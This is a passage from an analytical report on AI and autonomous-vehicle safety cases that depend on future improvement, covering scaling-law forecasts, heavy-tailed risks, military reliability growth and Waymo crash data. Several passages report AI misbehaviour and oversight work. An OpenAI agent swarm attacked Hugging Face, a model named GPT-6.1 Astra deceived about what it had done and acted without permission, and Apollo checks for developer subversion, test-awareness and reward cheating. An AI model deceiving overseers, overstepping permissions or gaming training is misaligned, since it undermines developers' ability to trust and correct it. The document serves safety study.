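The developer has three months before the risk exceeds the limit and needs one month to respond, which leaves two months to notice the failure. If noticing it takes six weeks, the developer has more than two weeks to spare. If it takes ten, the risk is above the limit for about a week before the response takes effect.

Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month period arbitrarily and describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The simulation also assumes that a failure of the safeguards doesn't prompt more people to make an attempt. If news of a failure led more people to try, the risk would reach the limit sooner. If someone could cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month period would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

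This safety case doesn't depend on anyone inventing a better safeguard, because the developer can restrict access instead, just as the hospital can withdraw a shuttle it doesn't know how to repair. A reviewer can assess a promise to restrict access more easily than a promise to improve, but she still has to decide whether the developer would keep it. In the example, the only evidence for the one-month response is the developer's own policy. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release, and records of those drills would be better evidence. Restricting access also works only if the developer still controls it, which it doesn't once other people have downloaded the model.

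OpenAI has set much shorter time limits for some of its own training. In July 2026, a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up a concern. If the alert points to a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

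Even in one hour, the research system in the debate example would do between three and seven hours of human work, since it does a week or two's worth in 12 hours. The hour also starts only when the monitoring detects something.

### Revising the safety case as evidence arrives

A developer can respond quickly only if someone knows which claims the new evidence affects. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a management system for "dynamic safety cases", which developers revise throughout an AI system's life. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this proposal by linking claims in the safety case to live measurements. Software would update the case after each round of design or testing, an outside body would check it, and a registry would keep the approved versions.

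Suppose a developer claims that its model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, because it scores 30% on a relevant test and specialists consider anything below 50% safe. Then a new version scores 52%. A dynamic safety case would immediately mark the claim, and every conclusion that depends on it, as unsupported. Someone would then have to find another argument or restrict the model.

The developer also has to leave room for the score to rise between tests. The margin it needs is

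rate of increase × (time between tests + time to respond)

Suppose the developer must respond before the score reaches 50%. If the score rises by 4 points a month, the developer tests every three months and a response takes one month, the margin is 16 points, so the developer should act once the score reaches 34%. At 33%, it could wait for the next test, when the score would be 45%, and finish responding when the score was 49%. If it tested monthly, it could wait until 42%.

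Lee and colleagues describe a problem for companies that build products on someone else's model. The supplier may update the model without telling them, so their safety cases may describe a version that is no longer running. Revising the safety case more often won't help a company that doesn't know the model has changed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify finished systems at deployment, with monitoring afterwards. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A dynamic safety case would keep the justification for deployment up to date, but it would come too late to influence the original design.

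### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

Training can be dangerous even if the developer never releases the model, because AI agents act while they learn. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company wanted to test its safeguards and get more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first.

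In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and use versions of the model from partway through training to look for gaps in the containment.

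Bu Shuqing gives more detail on the review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. A second staff member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, the company must start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

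None of these requirements lets a team claim credit for alignment it expects from later training. Instead, the team's safeguards have to work on a model that doesn't exist yet, because the model may be much more capable by the end of the run than the version tested at the start.

The team also cannot assume that more training will make the model better behaved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and OpenAI cancelled its release.

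The guidelines are less demanding than the word "required" suggests. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also do not cover internal or external deployment. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempt at harmful behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, much as Koopman and Wagner want developers to respond to near misses.

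OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is similarly cautious about alignment. It says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. During training, the company relies heavily on containment and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". This resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to put as little trust as possible in the learned component.

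That month, OpenAI also brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can check all of this using existing models and records.

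Other developers have published less about safety cases for training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) deals with misuse, and would justify deployment by showing either that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that safeguards control it. Neither argument depends on future improvement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents. It also reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. The industry could raise its limits on capability as confidence in safety methods grows, so the improvement would have to come before the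 higher limits.

Expected improvement has more influence on the decision to start using a model than on a later decision to restore access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. By then it was relying on changes it had already made, but it had learned what to change from failures that no one knew about when staff began using the model. OpenAI considers this a point in favour of gradual deployment, and reports that improving the model's results on the new tests made it safer in real use.

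David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before leaving the company, thinks this approach will fail with autonomous agents. He argued in October 2026 that developers can't count on fixing problems as they appear, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals. In Christiano's terms, Robinson denies that the stakes are low. He wants AI companies to have redundant protection like that in nuclear power plants and busy airports, so that one human mistake can't lead to a disaster.

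## Whether more data reduces dangerous failures predictably

When researchers train the same kind of model on larger datasets, its average error often falls along a smooth curve, which they can extend to predict the effect of data they haven't yet collected. This gives some support to developers who hope to fix problems as data comes in, but it is much less clear that the failures that injure people follow such a curve.

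### From a curve to a forecast

A learning curve gives a model's error for each amount of training data. Many curves come close to a power law, in which the error is proportional to

*n*^(−*a*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and a larger *a* means faster improvement. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/*a*) times as much data. That is 10 times as much when *a* is 1 (as in the bound *N*/(e*T*) for software with a known number of faults), 100 times when *a* is 0.5, and about 2,150 times when *a* is 0.3. Suppose the shuttle's pfd followed a curve with *a* = 0.3 and was 1 in 1,000 after training on 3,000 trips. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 6.5 million trips, or more than 1,000 years at 500 trips a month.

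To estimate *a*, researchers train the model on several small samples and measure its error each time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line with a slope of −*a*, so they can draw the line and extend it. If a model gets 10% of cases wrong after 1,000 examples and 5% after 10,000, the line has *a* = 0.3. But real curves often flatten out, because some error remains however much data the model has. Researchers then add a floor:

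error = floor + *b* × *n*^(−*a*)

A curve with a floor of 2% can pass through the same two points as the straight line:

| Training examples | Forecast without a floor | Forecast with a 2% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25% | 2.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.6% | 2.2% |

A developer who needs an error of 1% will reach it with about two million examples under one forecast and never under the other. Researchers can't tell from the small samples which forecast is right, so they hold back the results from their largest datasets and check which formula predicts them.

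Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this at Nvidia with a model that looks at a camera image and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. They trained it on ten datasets, each twice as large as the last, from 16 hours of driving to 8,192. They fitted four formulas to the results up to 512 hours and kept the one that best predicted the results at 1,024 and 2,048. Then they refitted it and forecast how much data the model would need to match the errors they had measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours. For the largest dataset, they got:

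| Type of driving | Error in final position with 8,192 hours | Hours of data forecast for that error |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 0.91 m | 4,793 |
| Keeping in lane | 0.88 m | 4,931 |
| Changing lane | 1.54 m | 10,000 |
| Turning | 1.73 m | 2,789 |

Seven of the eight forecasts for the two largest datasets were too optimistic. In those seven cases, the model needed 1.4 to 2.9 times as much data as predicted, and the error was largest for turning.

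The same misses are small when measured in metres. For all driving, the predicted error at 8,192 hours was at most about 2 cm too low. Because the curve was nearly flat by then, even that small difference in error meant a large mistake about how much data the model would need. A developer can use a forecast like this to predict fairly accurately how good the next version will be, and still be badly wrong about when the model will reach a target.

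The curve fitted to all ten datasets implied that reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000. According to the fitted formula, no amount of data would reduce the error by more than about 7%. But a larger model matched the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours. Part of that limit therefore came from the smaller model, and the forecast would have stopped applying once the developer changed the model.

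### Whether driving improves as well

These errors come from comparing the model's predicted path with the path a person took, which researchers call an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, where its steering affects the situations it faces next. When Naumann and colleagues ran a closed-loop test on two quiet stretches of motorway, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about 1 km, but the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours.

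They attribute this partly to how such models learn. A model that copies human drivers sees few examples of a car drifting out of its lane, because people rarely let that happen. When the model's own small errors lead to an unfamiliar situation, it hasn't learned how to recover. More data from ordinary driving adds few examples of recovery.

Waymo's results are more encouraging. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. In closed-loop simulation, the number of failed scenarios fell roughly as a power law plus a constant. However, the curve plots failures against computing power, with model size and data increasing together. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the best allocation was a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as much data. A developer who only collected more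 data couldn't expect the same improvement.

A scenario also counted as a failure if the car got much further or much less far than the human driver had, so some of the improvement may have come from cars falling far behind the human driver less often. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their similar fits for path errors would have to cover a far wider range of computing power to establish a power law. They also used only data from human safety drivers, which leaves open how much a model would learn from data gathered while it was driving, the kind that early deployment is supposed to provide.

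A model's design can determine whether its gains from more data shrink as the dataset grows. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs on 220 short simulated routes. One predicts a single plan, so if some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it may learn to aim for the middle. The other, a diffusion planner, learns the range of drivers' behavior and picks from it. The single-plan design improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion planner improved steadily with each doubling of the data, up to the largest dataset tested.

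With the extra data, their final system completed 73% of the routes, compared with 55% before. It also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which the version trained on less data couldn't do. Extra data can therefore produce a safety skill that a curve fitted to smaller datasets would have given little reason to expect. The system still failed on 27% of routes, and it ran a red light in 19% of those failures. Holtz and colleagues suspect it had learned misleading cues. In one case it drove through a red light once the pedestrians had crossed.

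### Curves that go the wrong way

All these forecasts assume that more data helps, or at least does no harm. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) says AI researchers usually expect this, and collects cases where it fails. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how common such cases are in ordinary classification problems, such as predicting a category from a table of measurements. They trained each algorithm on many sample sizes, 25 times per size, and counted a departure from this expectation only if it was statistically significant.

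In about 14% of the learning curves, error rose at some point as data increased, or improvement sped up instead of steadily slowing down. In about 7% of cases, the error at the largest sample size was significantly higher than it had been with less data. The statistical test could wrongly flag up to 5%, so the true share may be smaller. Standard formulas also fitted badly on curves that rose, with a typical squared error more than ten times as large as on curves that did not.

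The risk of an ill-behaved learning curve depended heavily on the algorithm. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for a basic neural network and 58% for one kind of support vector machine. Putting all the inputs on a common scale removed most of the problem for the neural network. Yan and colleagues used small tables of data and default settings, so their percentages don't apply to the large networks that drive cars. But the results give a reviewer a reason to ask for the system's own measured curve instead of assuming that learning curves go down.

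Large language models have smoother curves, at least for the loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Performance on particular tasks is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed the expected linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), performance on some tasks jumps suddenly, gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then recovers.

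Accuracy is easier to predict when it is averaged over many tasks. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) describes an attempt to predict accuracy from loss that claimed success only for the average over many carefully chosen tasks. A prediction of average accuracy is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a larger model. But a safety case usually depends on one task, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack or stopping for a wheelchair, and accuracy on that task may be unpredictable.

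### What the average leaves out

Average error can fall exactly as predicted while dangerous failures become more common. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the shuttle's network misjudges 5% of ordinary situations and 50% of dangerous ones. Its average error is 5.05%. After retraining, it misjudges 2.5% of ordinary situations and 60% of dangerous ones. The average error has almost halved, to 2.56%, but the shuttle is now more likely to hit someone.

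Holtz and colleagues' results show that average path error can be only loosely connected to how often a system succeeds. Two versions of their system had almost the same average path error, 1.45 m and 1.43 m, but one succeeded on 36% of the routes and the other on 57%. The second version did better because it limited how much detail about the surroundings reached the planner, which apparently stopped the planner from relying on irrelevant landmarks.

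In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what improves inside driving models with more data. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to identify where each model expected other vehicles to be one to four seconds later. With more training data, the models drove better and got better at ignoring distant vehicles. For the model that imitated human drivers, the improvement in driving levelled off at around 20,000 scenes.

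Before a collision, however, that model's attention to the area around the car rose clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. A model trained by trial and error in simulation had far fewer collisions but showed a similar pattern. When Jeon and colleagues corrected a model's internal prediction about another vehicle, or made it predict a conflict, its planned path changed in well over half the cases they examined. With the prediction changed, the models could often plan around a danger they had failed to predict.

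To avoid the average by fitting a curve to dangerous failures alone, a developer would have to measure the rate of those failures at every point on the curve. Measuring a failure rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes about 100 failures. If the shuttle's pfd is 1 in 10,000, each point would require about a million trips and cause about 100 injuries. In practice, the developer would again have to rely on simulated crashes or near misses.

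Simulated tests of rare situations can be very small too. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports that the driving model Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8% of simulated events involving cyclists, work zones, unusual vehicles or complicated junctions. Ten collisions in 17 events would give that figure, and the percentages for the separate categories also look like results from a few scenes each. A test that small is enough to show that the model has a serious problem, but far too small to show how quickly more data is fixing it.

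### Situations nobody has met

Training can't directly correct a failure in a situation that never occurs in the data. How much this matters depends on how many kinds of dangerous situation there are, as well as on their total probability. Suppose the shuttle meets some dangerous situation on 1 trip in 1,000, and there are *K* equally likely kinds. After *n* trips, the chance that it has never met a given kind is about

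e^(−0.001*n*/*K*)

which is also the expected share of the danger that lies in kinds it has never met:

| Kinds of dangerous situation | Share in unmet kinds after 1 million trips | After 10 million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically none | practically none |
| 100 | 0.005% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90% |

In every row, the shuttle meets about 1,000 dangerous situations in a million trips. If these are of ten kinds, it meets each kind about 100 times, which gives its developer plenty of examples to learn from. If there are 1,000 kinds, it never meets about 368 of them. If the developer perfectly fixed every kind the shuttle had met, and none of those fixes helped with the other kinds, the chance of meeting an unfixed danger on a given trip would fall only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,700.

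Koopman (2018) made a similar comparison for cars in slides for a NASA workshop. He imagined a car that has an unsafe surprise every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testers see each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000, testers see about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

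Koopman calls the second case a heavy tail, in which very rare kinds of event together make up much of the risk. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, from his newsletter, compares this to learning about a lottery from too little data to include a grand prize winner, with a severe crash as the negative equivalent of the grand prize. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. He left open whether the real world is like this, putting a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

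Heavy tails may also explain why some learning curves fall so slowly. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) considers a model that has to learn many patterns, where the *k*th most common has a probability proportional to *k*^(−*α*), with *α* above 1. After *n* examples, the model has typically met the patterns with a probability above about 1/*n*, which are roughly the *n*^(1/*α*) most common ones. The probability of all the rest is proportional to

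*n*^(−(*α* − 1)/*α*)

This is a power law with *a* = (*α* − 1)/*α*. If *α* is 2, *a* is 0.5. If *α* is 1.43, *a* is 0.3, and cutting the error tenfold takes 2,150 times the data. If *α* is 1.1, the same cut takes 100 billion times the data. If the model needs to see each pattern several times to learn it, the error is higher but *a* is unchanged. The theory assumes that the model has enough capacity and computing power, and that it learns nothing about one pattern from another.

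### Estimating what is missing

A developer doesn't have to guess how heavy the tail is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate that he credited to Alan Turing. It puts the probability that the next trip brings a kind nobody has met at

number of kinds met exactly once / number of trips

This holds because a kind with probability *p* turns up exactly once in *n* trips with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Dividing by *n* leaves *p* multiplied by the chance that *n* − 1 trips all miss it. Summing over every kind gives the expected total probability of the kinds still unmet after *n* − 1 trips, which is almost the same as after *n*.

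In the shuttle example with 1,000 kinds, the operator should expect to meet about 368 of them exactly once in a million trips. The estimate is therefore 368 in a million, or 37% of the total danger, which matches the table. The estimate would also distinguish Koopman's two cases after a billion miles. With 100 kinds of surprise, testers would probably have seen no kind exactly once, whereas with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of their 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind.

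The operator can also close the list of known kinds and count further trips to get a bound with a stated level of confidence. By the 3/*n* rule, and on the same assumptions as before, 3,000 more trips without a new kind would support a claim that the chance of meeting one is below 1 in 1,000 per trip.

The estimate depends on what the operator counts as a kind. If every trip is treated as unique, the estimate is always 100%. If "pedestrian" is a single kind, the list will be complete within days, but it won't show whether the system has encountered a wheelchair user crossing at dusk. The operator also has to notice surprises that did no harm. A kind the system hasn't encountered isn't necessarily dangerous, because a network may handle it well after learning from similar cases.

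A developer can search for rare situations instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) used about 30,000 hours of real driving, divided into 23 types of scenario. According to Jeon and colleagues, it found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate curve to each category of data and kept adding data from the category predicted to bring the most improvement. Their method beat other ways of choosing data on a score for following driving rules, with up to 80% less data. Both results suggest that the choice of data can matter more than the amount. But a developer can only seek more data in categories that someone has already thought of.

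### What retraining can break

A retrained model can also fail in situations that the old one handled. If the old version got 90% of test cases right and the new one gets 92%, the update may have fixed 2% of the cases and broken none, or fixed 10% and broken 8%. A developer can find out which happened by comparing the versions case by case, but many report only the two totals.

Holtz and colleagues' results show such a trade-off. Replacing the single-plan design with the diffusion planner raised the success rate slightly, from 57.4% to 59.4%. Their measure of failures from inappropriate acceleration and braking fell from 0.447 to 0.423, but their measure of failures from choosing a bad path rose from 0.055 to 0.094. This update changed the design rather than the data, but with either kind of update, a developer who looked only at the success rate would miss such a change in the types of failure.

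*OpenLongTail* gives another example, on much weaker evidence. Alpamayo 1.5 collided less often than Alpamayo R1 in scenes with unusual vehicles (33% versus 50%) but more often in scenes with cyclists (100% versus 50%). Its overall collision rate was slightly higher. With so few scenes, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Regression tests may miss a rare case that an update breaks, because nobody would have had a reason to write a test for it if the old network happened to handle it correctly.

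### When the conditions change

A learning curve describes a particular mix of situations. Naumann and colleagues used the same mix in all their datasets: 92% lane keeping, 5% turning and 3% lane changes. If the same model drove a city route with 60% lane keeping, 30% turning and 10% lane changes, its average error would rise by more than a quarter. By comparison, doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours had cut the error by less than 3%.

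Some changes make driving easier but still cause more failures. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles from their simulated roads, their models ran off the road more often. The models had apparently come to rely on traffic as a cue for where to drive, since nearly all their training scenes had some. More training data reduced the effect. An operator who tested the shuttle at busy times and then added a night service could have the same problem.

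Retraining on data from use can also undermine the forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that a language model's loss corresponds closely to its abilities, even across different designs and sizes, as long as the training data stays the same. Adding each month's data from use changes the training data, so the relation between loss and ability that held during development may no longer hold for the updated model. The developer would have to measure it again.

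### Forecasts that could go into a safety case

A forecast is most credible for a known failure that happens often enough to measure. Suppose the shuttle brakes too late for a dummy in a wheelchair in one closed-track test out of 20, and the developer has measured that rate through several doublings of the training data. It could reasonably forecast the rate after one more doubling if the network and track stay the same. It should also allow for the size of its past forecasting errors, which for a developer with Nvidia's record would mean planning for about three times as much data as the curve suggested. The developer can test the retrained shuttle on the track before it carries anyone, so the safety claim can rest on that test and the forecast is needed only to justify the plan.

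At the help desk, average error is the harm that matters, so a forecast of average error can support the claim directly. The developer would need a record of accurate forecasts on held-out data and a way to notice when customers start asking different questions.

A curve of average error could not support a claim that the shuttle's pfd will fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Even perfect performance on every known kind of danger would leave the claim unsupported if the chance of meeting an unknown kind is still 1 in 2,700 per trip and nobody can show that the shuttle would handle it. Koopman proposes making cars robust to novelty and able to detect when they face a surprise. For the shuttle, that could mean a guard that stops it whenever the scene looks unfamiliar. The operator would have to test the guard on situations deliberately kept out of its training, and could do this before the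 service starts.

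## Whether promised improvements have arrived

A developer whose safety case relies on future improvement is making a forecast, and a reviewer can compare it with how earlier forecasts turned out. American military programmes have a long record of such forecasts because they plan reliability improvements before they build anything. Among driverless-car companies, Waymo publishes enough data to track its crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles.

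### Military equipment

The US Department of Defense gives each new system a reliability requirement, such as an average of 100 hours between failures. Programme managers then plan how rounds of testing and repair will bring the prototype up to that figure. The system should meet the requirement before the department approves it for purchase. A failure here means the equipment stops doing its job, which isn't always dangerous.

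The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) reports that the perceived urgency of deploying new technology often leads the Department of Defense to field systems that have not shown adequate reliability. Half of the 52 major systems in the report's count for 2006 to 2011 fell short. The report also cites figures from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which show that 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had not demonstrated their required reliability. In the same figures, nine of 15 systems (60%) missed their targets in fiscal 2011, compared with 46%, 34% and 25% in the three preceding years.

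With so few systems a year, the yearly figures vary a lot by chance. Even so, if the long-run failure rate of 30% had still applied in fiscal 2011, the chance of nine or more failures among 15 systems would have been only about 1.5%.

A reviewer who knew only that half of the 52 systems had fallen short would give the next one about a 50% chance of arriving as planned, well below the 75% the car company needed to break even in the earlier case. The military rarely has to decide based on such odds because, as the National Research Council notes, a system that misses a requirement can still enter full-rate production.

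The National Research Council thinks reliability depends on having enough money and time at the design stage, and on requirements that engineers can achieve and test. A common planning rule shows why the design stage matters so much. It makes the average time between failures grow in proportion to

*T*^*a*

where *T* is the total testing time. If *a* is 0.3, doubling the time between failures takes about ten times as much testing. A prototype that starts at 50 hours can therefore reach 100 hours with a tenfold increase. If a hurried design starts at 25 hours, it needs a hundredfold increase, and few programmes could afford that.

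Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related* describes a more recent case, a jamming system for Navy aircraft that improved but still fell short. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, credited the Navy with "substantial progress" in fiscal 2024, but the jammer still had reliability problems, by then mainly in its software. DOT&E could not yet draw firm conclusions about whether it was effective or suitable for use, while the first unit to deploy with it was already saying "so far, so good". Both judgements may be correct, since a crew can be happy with equipment that has not yet run long enough to demonstrate its reliability.

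DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the following year's tests. FlightGlobal reports that a new infrared sensor for the F/A-18 fighter could detect targets but had reliability problems during operational testing.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares the crash rates of its driverless cars with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and cover passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. Waymo adjusts them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because many people don't report minor injuries to the police, it also raises the human rate of injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported.

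The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures for March and June 2026. The earlier count of airbag crashes comes from Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The intervals use the same kind of calculation as Waymo's. They treat the human figure as exact, which makes little difference because human drivers cover so many more miles.

| Type of crash | Driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
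|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 220.6 million (to March 2026) | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 220.6 million (to March 2026) | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any injury | 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 44 million (Phoenix and San Francisco, to December 2024) | 13 | 78 | 83% | 71% to 91% |
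| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

These reductions are much too large to be due to chance. Even without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, so it does not report them separately.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. But it had 88 front-to-rear crashes compared with an expected 169, a reduction of 48%, and these made up almost half of its injury crashes.

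Insurance claims also give some support. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles* found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The study is not fully independent, because Waymo worked on it with the reinsurance company Swiss Re. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports on driverless crashes. It has no mileage data, so it can't compare crash rates, but the mix of crash types it found is consistent with Waymo's large reductions in crashes at intersections and crashes that involve no other vehicle.

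Waymo's results apply to the roads its cars use. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Waymo adds that its cities have little snow, and that the human mileage data do not allow it to adjust for time of day.

### Whether Waymo's cars became safer

*Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) found no reported injuries in Waymo's first million driverless miles. By June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. This increase does not mean that the cars got worse, because by the 3/*n* rule, a million miles without an injury could only support an upper bound of three injury crashes per million miles, not far below the present human rate of 3.77. The data to June 2026 make any rate above about 0.8 unlikely, so the upper bound has fallen by almost three-quarters.

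Waymo's advantage over human drivers has changed very little. In an early comparison covering 7.1 million miles, its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes. Waymo reported 82% fewer at 170 million miles, and the figure was still 82% at 271 million. The reduction in airbag crashes went from 83% to 82%. The extra miles made both estimates more precise but did not show that the cars had improved.

Waymo's software could have improved even with a stable crash rate. Waymo entered new cities during this period, and cars without those improvements might have crashed more often there. The new streets may also have been easier and the software slightly worse. The overall rate is consistent with either explanation.

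From March to June 2026, Waymo's injury crash rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles. The benchmark rate for human drivers also fell, from 3.91 to 3.77, either because the cars drove more on quieter streets or because Waymo revised the benchmark. The gap between the two rates therefore barely changed in percentage terms, with Waymo's rate 81.9% below the benchmark in March and 82.1% below it in June.

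Waymo's rate of serious crashes may have fallen, but the evidence is weak. The 92% reduction it reported at 170 million miles implies about three serious crashes. It still had only three at 271 million miles, so it appears to have driven about 100 million more miles without another. But even if the crash rate had been constant, there would have been about a one in four chance that all three crashes fell in the first 170 million miles. Waymo also relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and marks a crash as "unknown" if the report has not arrived, so some recent serious crashes may be missing from the count.

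One comparison suggests a large improvement. Waymo explains its statistics with an example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The total was 80 by June 2026, which would mean 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so many of the crashes coming that early would have been about one in a thousand.

But this is hard to believe, because the count for the first 44 million miles was 13 airbag crashes. Getting from 13 to 34 by 71 million miles would have required the crash rate to more than double for a while and then fall by about 70%. The two cities in the earlier count account for only part of the difference in mileage, so a difference in how Waymo counted crashes seems more likely than such a swing in the crash rate.

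Waymo has changed the comparison in other ways too. In January 2025, it published data for adjusting the human benchmark to the areas where its cars drive. In September 2025, it replaced a combined result for Phoenix and San Francisco with one for all locations. Both changes may well have made the comparison fairer, but they make it harder to see a trend.

Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because separating them would make the results less precise. If a new version reduced injury crashes by 20%, the company would need about 525 million miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5% significance level. It drove 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace each version would take more than two and a half years. Even an update that halved injury crashes would need about 73 million miles with each version, or over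 four months of driving.

Waymo therefore can't wait for injury data before approving an update. The road record can later show that Waymo's approval process let through a much worse system, but it is poor evidence of whether the latest release was slightly better than the one before.

### Cruise

Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo and had a very different record. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares their early crash rates there:

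| Driver | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| People driving for Uber | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless pilot | 14.1 |
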